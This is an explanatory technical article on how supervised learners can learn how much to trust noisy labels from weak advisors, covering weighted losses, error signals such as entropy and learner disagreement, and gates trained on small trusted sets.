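# Learning how far to trust a fallible advisor in supervised learning

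## What is a learned gate on a fallible advisor's advice?

In supervised learning, a computer model, the learner, improves at a task by fitting examples that come with answers, or labels. A spam filter, for instance, can learn from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Correct labels are often expensive because a physician or another expert has to supply them, so practitioners use cheaper ones from crowd workers, hand-written rules or other models. Any such source is an advisor, also called a weak supervisor, teacher, annotator or labelling function, depending on the field. Advisors make mistakes, and a learner that fits every label it gets will tend to learn some of those mistakes.

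A gate is a rule or model that sets how strongly each piece of advice affects training. It outputs a trust weight, usually a number between 0 and 1. A hard gate only accepts or rejects advice, while a soft gate also allows values in between. A gate is learned when its rule comes from data rather than from someone's guess about how good the advisor is.

Trust in this sense differs from both probability and accuracy. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of an untrusted source that reports something the listener already believes. The report is probably true, but it still deserves little weight. Similarly, someone building a fairer screening tool for job applications may want to give past hiring decisions a low weight even if the records are perfectly accurate.

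The gate works only during training. The advisor is gone after that, and its errors remain only in what the learner has learned. Learning to defer is a separate subject, in which a system decides at prediction time whether to answer each case itself or hand it to an expert. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes deferral as a routing policy between human and model, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits it to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

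### The weighted loss

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $a(x)$ the advisor's label. The learner is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters. For each of $n$ training inputs, it gets $x_i$ and the advice $a_i = a(x_i)$, but not $y_i$. There may also be a trusted set, usually small, of examples whose labels are assumed to be correct. Running the advisor on the trusted inputs gives both $a(x)$ and $y$ for each one, and comparing them is the only direct way to see where the advisor is wrong.

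A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction falls from its target. The usual one for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to that label. A learner that gives the advised label probability 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11; at probability 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each parameter, and training consists of many small steps against it. A gate enters as a multiplier on each term:

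$$L(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i, a_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i), a_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $w$ is the trust weight. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary training. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, minimise a loss of this kind and require the weights to be non-negative, because minimising a negative loss can make training unstable. With cross-entropy, the loss on a label grows without limit as its probability goes to zero, so if the weight is negative, the learner can keep reducing the weighted loss by lowering that probability. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, also cap the weights at 1.

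The relative sizes of the weights matter much more than their overall scale. Halving all the weights halves every gradient, so training takes smaller steps towards the same minimum. Ren and colleagues therefore rescale the weights in each batch of examples to sum to one, so that their overall scale doesn't affect the speed of training.

### Scaling, mixing and dropping

The most literal gate scales each example's loss. In *Avoiding Your Teacher's Mistakes* (2017), Dehghani, Severyn and colleagues train two networks together. One learns the task from a large body of advice. The other learns from a small trusted set and gives each piece of advice a confidence score. The score multiplies the gradient, so a label with score 0.25 moves the parameters a quarter as far as the same label with score 1. The experiments used crude advisors, namely a standard word-matching formula for ranking documents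 and a word list for judging sentiment. Repeating an example also scales its loss, since two copies count like one copy with weight 2. Richardson points out that duplicates in a dataset therefore set trust levels that nobody intended.

Other gates keep the example at full strength and change its target. They rely on soft labels, which spread probability over the possible answers instead of naming one. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a picture of a cat to which a model assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. Entropy measures how spread out such a label is: about 1.16 bits in this case, against 2 bits for four equally likely animals and 0 for a plain "cat". A mixing gate forms the target

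$$\tilde a_i = \lambda_i a_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,q_i$$

where $q_i$ is some other opinion about the same input. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), by Reed and colleagues, $q_i$ is the learner's own current prediction. Suppose the advisor labels an email as spam, the learner puts the chance of spam at 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The target for spam becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, uses a relative of this when a weaker model labels data for a stronger one, adding a loss term that reinforces the stronger model's own predictions even where they contradict the advice.

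Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the loss on the mixed target equals $\lambda$ times the loss on the advice plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the loss on $q$. So a mixing gate is a scaling gate plus a second advisor, which gets whatever trust the first one loses. Fan and Li (2026) object to this in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*. On CIFAR-100N, a set of small images with human labelling mistakes, they looked at the examples whose given labels seemed cleanest. The model's replacement target agreed with the given label on 99.7% of these examples but was correct on only 74.7%. A replacement from a model trained on bad labels can repeat them. Fan and Li score the two sources separately, giving the label a weight equal to its score $s$ and the replacement a weight of $(1-s)$ times its own score. If the label scores 0.2 and the replacement 0.3, the replacement's weight is 0.24, whereas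 mixing would give it 0.8.

Distillation, which trains a learner to match another model's output probabilities, usually has the same two-part structure. Fang and colleagues give the standard loss as the cross-entropy on the observed label plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the gap between the two models' probabilities. Here the competing opinion is the dataset label, and $\lambda$ is the trust weight on the advisor.

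The crudest option is to keep or drop each example, which is the weighted loss with every weight set to 0 or 1. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) defines a trust function as any rule that maps features of an input and its advised label to a score in [0, 1], without access to the correct label. These scores could scale the loss, but the paper uses them to keep the top-scoring examples and discard the rest. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) applies a hard gate to whole prompts. The advisor, a language model, attempts each problem several times, a verifier checks its answers, and the advice on that problem is used only if enough attempts pass.

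### One weight for an advisor, or one for each example

Early work focused on which labellers to trust. Dekel and Shamir's *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (2009) presented an algorithm that reduces the influence of incompetent or malicious labellers, without needing prior information about them or several labels for the same item. *REALM* (2026) still takes this approach, learning a single reliability score for each annotator while it fine-tunes a language model, without any labels known to be correct. It ranked the annotators correctly in every setting tested. The scores themselves were less dependable, especially on a task with only two possible answers, where even the reliable annotator scored 0.28.

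A global weight of this kind shifts influence from worse advisors to better ones. With one advisor and no other terms in the loss, it only changes the step size. It starts to matter when the loss also includes another training signal, such as trusted labels or the learner's own predictions.

It also assumes that an advisor is equally good on every input. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, say this assumption is often flawed, since a sharp image is easier to label than a noisy one and annotators differ in what they know. Their model lets each annotator's error level vary with the input. Fourteen years later, Fang and colleagues similarly argue that in distillation $\lambda$ should ideally be a function $\lambda(x)$ that rises where the advisor is trustworthy.

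According to *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015), the first theory of the problem also dates from 2012. In *Learning from Weak Teachers*, Urner, Ben David and Shamir (2012) modelled advisors whose labels are probably right in regions where all the examples share a label but may get worse near the boundary between classes. A crowd worker might behave this way, labelling obvious cases correctly and making mistakes on borderline ones. Their learner receives cheap labels for random examples and can also buy the correct label of any example it picks. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the cheap labels reduce the number of expert labels the learner has to buy. Zhang and Chaudhuri instead let the weak labeller be wrong anywhere.

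### Random slips and systematic errors

Where an advisor's errors occur matters more than how many it makes. Random errors are unrelated to the input, as when an annotator hits the wrong key. Systematic errors recur on an identifiable kind of input, as when a sentiment word list scores sarcastic praise as praise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that, in social science research, random errors make real relationships harder to detect, while systematic errors can bias the conclusions even in large samples.

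Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, make the difference exact. Take noise that ignores the input and favours no particular wrong label. As long as the correct label remains the most common one, a learner with enough data can fit the noisy labels as they stand and still arrive at the best classifier. Trouble begins at inputs where the most probable advised label is not the most probable correct one. For two labels, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of the first label and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that the advisor gives it. The relative signal strength at $x$ is

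$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\;0\right\}$$

The signal is 1 when the advice is as informative as the truth and 0 when the advice is wrong more often than not. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs may have little or no signal, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon/2$, no matter how many of those labels it uses.

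### A thousand items

Suppose an advisor gives each of 1,000 items one of two possible labels. It is right on 760 of the 800 items of kind A (95%) and 60 of the 200 items of kind B (30%). Overall it is right on 820 items, so its accuracy on a random sample will be about 82%.

Two advisors with that same 82% accuracy can lead the same learner to different results. One makes its mistakes at random over all inputs, so its signal strength is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64 everywhere. Given enough such data, a flexible learner gets every item right. The other is the advisor with the A and B problem. Even if its errors within each kind are random, the signal is 0.9 on A and 0 on B, and the same learner gets all of A right and all of B wrong. The learner's accuracy is then 80%, lower than the advisor's 82%.

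Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for learners that are linear in their labels and use squared loss. Such a learner inherits the part of an advisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their constructions, the advisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two worlds, but the learner's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

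A global weight of 0.82 treats A and B alike. A weight for each example can distinguish them, and the natural choice is 0.95 on A and 0.30 on B. These weights are calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the advice is right. A constant 0.82 is also calibrated over the whole set, but it can't separate right advice from wrong. AUROC measures that separation as the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The weights by kind score about 0.85, and they fall short of 1 because the 40 wrong labels on A outrank the 60 right ones on B.

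Even this gate leaves the learner wrong on B if it only scales the loss, because the 140 wrong labels still outnumber the 60 right ones and all 200 carry the same positive weight. Rejecting the advice on B leaves 800 labels, 95% of them correct, but none for B. The learner's predictions on B then depend on how well the pattern in A carries over. In this example they can't be worse than before, since the learner was already wrong on every B item, but the 95% figure alone wouldn't show that B has no labels.

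Reversing the advice on B does better. It corrects the 140 wrong labels, bringing the total number of correct labels to 900, and most labels are then correct for both kinds. Reversal requires exactly two possible labels, because with three or more, knowing that one is wrong is not enough to determine which is right. It is also risky, because reversing A by mistake would reduce the number of correct labels on A from 760 to 40.

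Someone also has to know that B is the problem. A random trusted set of 100 items would contain about 20 of kind B. The advisor should be right on about 6 of those, and would get 10 or more right by luck only about one time in twenty. Even a trusted set this small would therefore usually expose the fault, provided someone has already thought to sort the items into A and B.

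## Which signs show that a piece of advice may be wrong?

In practice, the items don't come sorted into A and B, so a gate uses signals. A signal is a number that can be computed for each example without the correct label and that tends to differ between right and wrong advice. Each signal rests on an assumption about what makes it rise or fall, but other causes can change it in the same way as a mistake does.

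### The advisor's uncertainty

An advisor that is itself a model usually gives a probability for each possible answer. A gate can use the entropy of these probabilities or their margin, the gap between the two highest. The cat picture, with 0.72 for cat and 0.20 for fox, has a margin of 0.52. Treating high entropy or a small margin as a warning assumes that the advisor spreads its probability over several answers when it gets an input it has not learned to handle.

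Probability also spreads when several answers are right. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model to name a desert animal. If the model divides its probability equally among N correct animals, each gets 1/N, and an uncertainty score based on that probability is log N. With eight animals, the score is 3 bits, even though all eight answers are correct.

To measure the effect, the researchers built 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five language models, scoring each measure by how much discarding the least certain answers improved the quality of the rest. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. The average entropy per token (a word or piece of a word) scored 0.593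 on the single-answer questions but 0.405 on those with several answers. All 16 measures scored lower on average when there were several answers, although some scored slightly higher on two of the five models. Scores also fell in a smaller test on two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

On the vague questions, by contrast, the models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered it confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary wrong answers. This is worse for a gate, which would give such advice a high weight. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty, but its method needs training questions already labeled for ambiguity.

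### Spread across repeated attempts

Another option is to run the advisor several times on the same input and measure how much its answers vary. A language model that picks its words partly at random will give varied answers, and researchers can group those with the same meaning, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", before measuring the spread. For other networks, and sometimes for language models, researchers use dropout, which disables random parts of the network on each run so that each run acts like a slightly different advisor.

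Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard way to split up the total entropy over such versions:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

$\theta$ stands for the advisor's parameters, which vary from version to version. The first term on the right is the average entropy within a version. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the versions differ from one another. If two versions both give two answers a 50% chance each, the total is 1 bit, all of it in the first term. If one version is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is mutual information. The first case is usually read as a question that the data leave open, and the second as uncertainty that more training data could remove. In principle, dropout could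 therefore distinguish a question with two good answers from a gap in the advisor's training.

Sampling alone can't show whether advice is wrong, because a model that can produce several good answers will give different ones on different attempts. In *Why Don't You Know?*, a measure based on entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions but only 0.429 on those with several acceptable answers. Neither method catches a systematic error, because every run repeats it. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree but are wrong.

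### Disagreement with the learner

The learner's own predictions can also suggest that a label is wrong. Networks tend to learn patterns that hold across many examples before they memorise exceptions, so early in training the learner should give a low probability to a label that breaks these patterns, which makes the loss high. Some methods use this loss directly, while others measure how far the learner's whole prediction is from the advised label, often with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

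When the advice names a single class, the divergence and the loss rank examples in the same order. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the divergence then depends only on the probability that the learner gives to that class. The loss also depends only on this probability, and both fall as it rises.

Lu and colleagues multiply the divergence by the ratio of the learner's highest class probability to its probability for the advised class, up to a cap. If the learner gives the advised class a probability of 0.10, the ratio is 8.5 when another class gets 0.85, but only 1 when all ten classes get 0.10. The ratio therefore gives more weight to disagreement when the learner strongly favours another class than when it is uncertain among many. Replacing the plain divergence with this version raised accuracy from 83.97% to 85.57% on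 CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from 55.80% to 56.67% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

A record of the whole training run holds more information than a single loss. In *Co-training for Low Resource Scientific Natural Language Inference*, Sadat and Caragea (2024) used as their advisor a rule that labels pairs of sentences from research papers by their linking phrase, such as "Therefore". They tracked the probability that a learner gave to each advised label over successive passes through the data, then computed its average and variability. A steadily high probability suggests that the label is correct, and a steadily low one suggests that it is wrong.

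They trained two learners, each on weights computed from the other. They computed one set of weights by adding the variability to the average and the other by subtracting it, so an uncertain example with average 0.4 and variability 0.3 got 0.7 in one set and 0.1 in the other before rescaling. With the language model RoBERTa, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over classes, rose from 78.08 with plain training to 79.62. Using two models and 2,000 human labels without any weights gave 78.52, so the weighting and the exchange between the learners account for about 1.1 points of the gain.

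### Wrong labels and rare examples

An example the learner finds hard may just be difficult or unusual, although Sadat and Caragea's weights are based on the assumption that it is probably mislabelled. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, distinguish mislabelled examples from outliers, which don't belong with the rest of the data, and from atypical examples, which are valid but rare. In more than 14,000 experimental setups, they planted each type in standard datasets and measured how well 13 scores found it.

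Scores based on the learner's confidence over the course of training did best overall. Wrong labels scattered uniformly at random were much easier to find than those that depended on the image, such as an automobile labelled as a truck. Atypical examples were also hard to find. None of the scores distinguishes between these types of difficulty, yet the right response depends on the type. The learner should give wrong labels less influence, but rare, valid examples may be worth keeping, and it may even be worth collecting more of them.

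The confusion is worst in datasets where a few classes have most of the examples. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, made a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest and half of the labels were wrong. The learner tended to predict a common class for correctly labelled images of a rare one, so these images also had high losses and could not be distinguished by loss from wrongly labelled images. Lu and colleagues found the same in their own experiments, and *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) also reports a large overlap between the two groups.

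An error rate that barely affects a common class can make the labels of a rare class unreliable. Suppose the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50. If 1% of the largest class is given the smallest class's label, 50 images will have that label wrongly, as many as have it correctly.

Studies disagree on whether a large loss is a sign of a wrong label. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) cites one study in which wrong labels in rare classes often had larger losses, and another in which neither loss nor confidence could separate them from correct ones. It also cites a third, in which the curve of the loss over training separated the two groups even though the loss at any one moment did not. This third result partly supports tracking an example's history, as Sadat and Caragea did.

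### Agreement with neighbouring examples

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and similar inputs usually get similar features. An advised label may be wrong if few of the example's nearest neighbours have the same label, or if the example's features are far from the class centroid, which is the average of the features of all examples with that label. Both checks assume that similar inputs have the same answer and that most of the nearby labels are correct. They can also flag a correct label when the example is unusual, since a penguin labelled as a bird may lie far from the other birds.

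Wei and colleagues measured how well distance from the centroid separated right labels from wrong ones on CIFAR-100, again with a 100-to-1 imbalance. With 20% of the labels wrong, the average AUROC was 0.95 for classes with more than 100 images and 0.83 for classes with fewer than 20. With 50% wrong, it was 0.92 and 0.74. Distance still helps identify wrong labels in rare classes, where loss largely fails, but it works least well there.

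An example's distance from its class centroid can be an unreliable sign of a wrong label, partly because wrong labels also shift the centroid. In one rare class shown by Lu and colleagues, only 53% of the examples shared the same true class, and the distances of right and wrong labels overlapped heavily. Recomputing the centroid from confidently predicted examples separated the two groups but didn't show which was right, because the confident examples in a rare class may be the mislabelled ones. They therefore had to add a rule that compares the centroid with those of other classes.

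Systematic errors can reverse this signal. In the example of the thousand items, the advisor is wrong on 70% of kind B. If a B item's neighbours are other B items with the same correct answer, a wrong label on it will match about 70% of their labels, and a right label only about 30%.

### The advisor's internal activations

The last source is the advisor's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the answer is right. This method relies on the activations holding information about correctness that the answer doesn't show. Some gates use trust scores computed from activations in this way.

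Activations also reflect how hard the question is, so a probe may do well just by recognising hard questions. *Learning More from Less* (2026) cites two studies that estimated difficulty directly from a model's internal signals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictors that used only the prompt and its category. Over all questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness. Within two narrower groups, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, which is consistent with no benefit. Probes did clearly better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision and so must appear in its computation, whereas correctness depends on the outside world.

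*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat probes in the usual setting, where a model writes an answer and a probe of its activations judges it. However, the activations held extra information in a task about following moves on a grid, designed so that the wording of a proposed answer gave no clue. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the margin in the model's output and 0.5 for guessing. Such findings may not carry over to new data, since *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which truthfulness signals generalised poorly from one dataset to another.

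### Testing whether uncertain advice leads to failure

Most of these studies compare a signal with labels. In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether following the advice would lead to a wrong answer. They studied a kind of distillation in which one language model is both learner and advisor. The learner writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The advisor, which has reference information in its prompt, gives probabilities for the next token at every point in that solution. High entropy in these probabilities could mean that the advisor's suggestions would not lead to a correct answer or that there are several good ways to continue.

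Their branch-viability test used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 84 math competition problems. The model first solved each problem from the ordinary prompt, and the researchers kept the 62 correct solutions. They then added the correct answer to the prompt and had the same model act as the advisor, scoring its own solution. From each solution they took up to five high-entropy points, at least 64 tokens apart, and recorded the advisor's three most probable next tokens at each.

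Next they forced each of those tokens into the text and let the model finish the solution six times. These continuations used the ordinary prompt, because a model with the answer in its prompt could recover from almost any bad token. A point counted as harmless variety if at least two of its three tokens each led to the right answer in five or more attempts. It counted as a failure if none of the three succeeded more than twice. The researchers left out the points in between.

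This gave 279 candidates from 61 problems, of which only 8 were failures. The other 271, or 97%, were points where the advisor was uncertain and at least two of its suggestions worked. To keep the comparison from turning into one between easy and hard problems, the researchers subtracted each problem's average from every score. They then computed how well each score separated the failures from the rest:

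| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over all tokens | 0.51 | 0.50–0.84 |
| Mutual information under dropout | 0.51 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Consistency across dropout runs (Dirichlet precision) | 0.54 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Entropy over the 16 most probable tokens | 0.57 | 0.51–0.72 |
| Earliness in the text | 0.83 | 0.66–0.95 |

Position in the text was the best predictor, with failures concentrated near the beginning. No measure of local uncertainty scored above 0.57. Because there were only 8 failures, the intervals are wide, and the one for entropy reaches 0.84. Entropy was also at a disadvantage because every candidate had high entropy, so the test shows little about whether high-entropy advice is worse than low-entropy advice. Liu and colleagues extend their criticism to the ratio between the advisor's and the learner's probabilities, but didn't include it among the scores.

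Another reason late advice may look reliable is that the text before it is right. Every text in the test came from a correct solution, so near the end most of the work was done and one odd token could do little harm.

Liu and colleagues turned the finding into a training method, position-weighted distillation. For a token at fraction $r$ of the way through the text, the trust weight is

$$w = 0.25 + 0.75\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-0.30}{0.10}\right)$$

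where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is about 0.29 at the start, 0.63 at 30% of the way through and 0.96 at 60%. Training texts stopped at 1,024 tokens, whereas the solutions in the test could run to about 16,000, so the same fraction may mean quite different stages of a solution.

The gains were small. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem rose from 75.19% to 76.20% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from 66.67% to 67.78% on the 2025 edition. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a one-point gain is fewer than four more correct answers in 360 attempts. Accuracy did not change on the easier MATH-500 problems and fell from 43.89% to 43.33% on HMMT 2025, another competition. The average gain over the four benchmarks was 0.39 points on Qwen3-4B, and 0.35 and 0.50 points on two other models.

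Unlike the original method, the new one also averaged the loss within each text before averaging across texts. The original scored 75.19% on AIME 2024, while the position weights alone scored 74.54% and the averaging change alone scored 74.72%. Only the two together beat the original, so the benchmark result is weak evidence that position by itself is a good trust signal.

### Ranking advice within a kind of input

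Liu and colleagues subtract each problem's average, which addresses a weakness that affects every signal here. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe comparing answers across questions can succeed by detecting which questions are hard. This doesn't work when it compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to comparisons across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they still helped to separate two answers to the same question.

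A gate needs a signal that ranks right advice above wrong advice among inputs of the same kind, especially the kinds where the advisor often errs. If the signal only identifies hard inputs, the gate will reject the right advice on them along with the wrong, and the learner may be left with no labels for those inputs.

A good overall AUROC doesn't guarantee this, as the thousand items show. Suppose a learner has trained on all the advice and has matched how often each label occurs, without memorising individual items. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on A and 0.30 on B. If each piece of advice is scored by the probability the learner gives it, which is the same as ranking by loss, the AUROC over all 1,000 items is about 0.94, better than the 0.85 of the weights by kind. The AUROC is 1 within A but 0 within B, where every wrong label scores 0.70 and every right one scores 0.30.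 A gate that kept the 900 highest-scoring labels would keep all 140 wrong labels on B and discard all 60 right ones.

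## How is a gate trained to predict whether the advice is correct?

Ranking by the learner's loss failed on kind B because the learner had learned the advisor's mistakes. A direct way around this is to use correct labels to train a gate. The advisor is run on the trusted set, each answer is marked right or wrong, and the gate is fitted to predict the mark from signals that don't need the correct label. The gate then scores the advice on all the other examples, and each score becomes the trust weight.

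On the thousand items, a gate that can tell the two kinds apart will learn to output about 0.95 for A and 0.30 for B. If its input doesn't distinguish them, it can only output the advisor's average accuracy, 0.82, for every item. The marks also have to be accurate, because if the trusted labels share the advisor's bias, its errors will be marked correct.

Predicting whether advice is correct is a yes-or-no problem, which is often easier to learn than the task itself. But the gate usually has far fewer training examples than the learner, and most methods are designed with that shortage in mind.

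### Sharing features with the learner

Dehghani and colleagues trained two networks together using this method, with a target for the confidence network that can take any value from 0 to 1. In their document-ranking task, each example is a query with two documents, and the label is the probability that the first document is the better match. The target is $1-|y-a|$, where $y$ is the label from human judgements and $a$ is the label from the word-matching formula. If $y$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.7, the target is 0.7.

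For sentiment, the target is 1 minus the average difference between the word list's label and the true label over the three classes. Suppose the word list gives a positive sentence 0.6 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for negative. The differences add up to 0.8, so the target is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. A completely wrong label scores 1/3, because at most two of the three differences can equal 1. Even a perfect confidence network would therefore give such a label a third of its full weight.

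One collection of news articles had human judgements for only 250 queries, but advice for about 6 million. To make the most of these trusted examples, the confidence network and the learner share the layers that turn an input into features. Training alternates at random between batches of trusted examples, which update the confidence network, and batches of advice, which update the learner in proportion to the confidence scores. Both kinds of batch update the shared layers.

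In ranking, most of the improvement came from sharing. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents come nearer the top, was 0.270 after training on the advice alone, 0.272 with a separately trained gate, and 0.302 with the shared version. For sentiment, where there were more than 11,000 labelled tweets, even the separate gate raised the F1 score from 0.672 to 0.718, and the shared version reached 0.736. Training on the advice and then fine-tuning on the trusted labels gave 0.283 for ranking and 0.708 for sentiment.

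Another option is to train a network on the trusted set to correct the advice. In ranking, this approach scored 0.242, below the 0.250 of the word-matching formula itself. Dehghani and colleagues argue that correcting a label takes more trusted data than judging it. A bad correction can also push the learner in the wrong direction, whereas a bad confidence score only changes the size of the step.

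### Fidelity-weighted learning

A second method from the same year does replace the advice, but only where the replacement looks reliable. Its names are easy to misread. In the work of Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, the "teacher" is a model fitted to the trusted set, and the advisor is the "weak annotator". Training has three steps:

1. The learner trains on all the advice, which gives it useful features.
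2. With those features fixed, a Gaussian process is fitted to the trusted examples. This is a statistical model that predicts a label together with an uncertainty $\Sigma(x)$, which grows with distance from the examples it was fitted to. It then labels every example, including those that already have advice.
3. The learner trains again on these new labels, with each step multiplied by $\exp(-\beta\,\Sigma(x))$.

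The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls as uncertainty rises. With $\beta = 1$, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.90, and an uncertainty of 2 gives about 0.14.

This weight measures confidence in the replacement label and doesn't directly estimate whether the advisor was right. The Gaussian process's label overrides what the learner learned from the advice where the process is certain, but barely changes the learner where it is uncertain. The advisor therefore keeps most of its influence far from the trusted examples, whether or not its advice is accurate there.

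On the news collection, fine-tuning on the trusted labels gave a mean average precision of 0.281. Fine-tuning on the Gaussian process's labels gave 0.298 without weights and 0.312 with them. On one sentiment test, the F1 scores for the same three methods were 0.708, 0.720 and 0.747. The weights account for roughly half of the gain in ranking and more than half in sentiment.

Dehghani and colleagues also tried drawing examples in proportion to their weights instead of using the weights to scale the steps. The learner improved quickly and then slowed, because the examples with the highest weights clustered around the trusted ones, so it kept drawing from the same regions.

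The best $\beta$ depends on the quality of both sources. In a toy problem where the learner had to recover a sine curve from a rough approximation and ten true points, $\beta = 1$ worked best. With only five true points, a higher value worked better because it left more of the advice in place. Lower values worked better when the advisor was very poor.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A gate can make two kinds of mistake, and one does more harm than the other. The gate in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* is a difference classifier, which predicts where a cheap labeller and an expert would disagree. The learner uses the cheap label if the classifier predicts agreement and asks the expert otherwise. A false alarm wastes one expert label, but a missed difference puts a wrong label into the training set. If the classifier keeps missing differences on the same kind of input,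 more data won't help, and the learner can settle on the wrong answer for those inputs.

Zhang and Chaudhuri set a limit on missed differences and choose, among the classifiers that meet it, the one that sends the fewest examples to the expert. A classifier that always predicts a difference meets any limit, but it sends every example to the expert.

The difference classifier also only has to work in the region where the learner requests labels, which is where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. If missed differences may affect at most 1% of all inputs, and this region holds 10% of all inputs, the difference classifier can miss differences on up to 10% of the inputs in the region. This looser requirement takes fewer expert labels to meet.

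The theory also explains why training such a gate can take relatively few expert labels. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error the learner is allowed beyond that of the best available classifier. When even that classifier makes some mistakes, the number of expert labels needed for the main task grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the number needed for the difference classifier grows only with $1/\varepsilon$. The work is purely theoretical, though, and the savings depend on how often the cheap labeller agrees with the expert near the boundary between classes, where the learner asks for labels.

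### A weight derived from the loss

It may seem natural to use the probability that the advice is right as its weight, but nothing so far proves that this is the best choice. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, instead derived a weight from the loss. Let $p$ be the chance that the advised label is wrong, and let $\ell$ be the loss that the learner's current prediction would have on the correct label. On the wrong label its loss is $d\,\ell$, where $d$ is called the distortion. The expected loss on the advice is then

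$$(1-p)\,\ell + p\,d\,\ell = \ell\,\big(1+p(d-1)\big)$$

Dividing by the bracket gives back $\ell$, so the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+p(d-1)}$$

Suppose there are two labels and $p$ is 0.3. If the learner gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105 on the correct label and 2.30 on the wrong one, so the distortion is about 22 and the weight is about 0.14. If the learner instead gives each label a probability of 0.5, the two losses are equal, so the distortion and the weight are both 1. The advice is wrong just as often in both cases, but the formula corrects the size of the loss, which wrong advice doesn't change in the second case.

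In practice $p$ and $d$ are unknown for most examples, so the method estimates them from the trusted set. It describes every example by two numbers, the advisor's margin and the learner's margin, and averages the errors and distortions of the nearest trusted examples. With 2,000 trusted examples, it uses about 22 neighbours. (The published description codes a correct advisor as 1 at this step, but the formula needs 1 to mean an error.)

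When the distortion is below 1, the formula gives a weight above 1. This happens when the learner assigns a higher probability to the wrong label than to the correct one, and so makes the same mistake as the advisor. Capping the weight at 1 keeps training from reinforcing the mistake further, but the wrong label still gets full weight.

The formula's guarantee also assumes that the weight changes as the learner does. In the experiments, Iliopoulos and colleagues computed the weights once, or once per pass through the data, and held them fixed in between. Like any fixed positive weights, these would not correct kind B.

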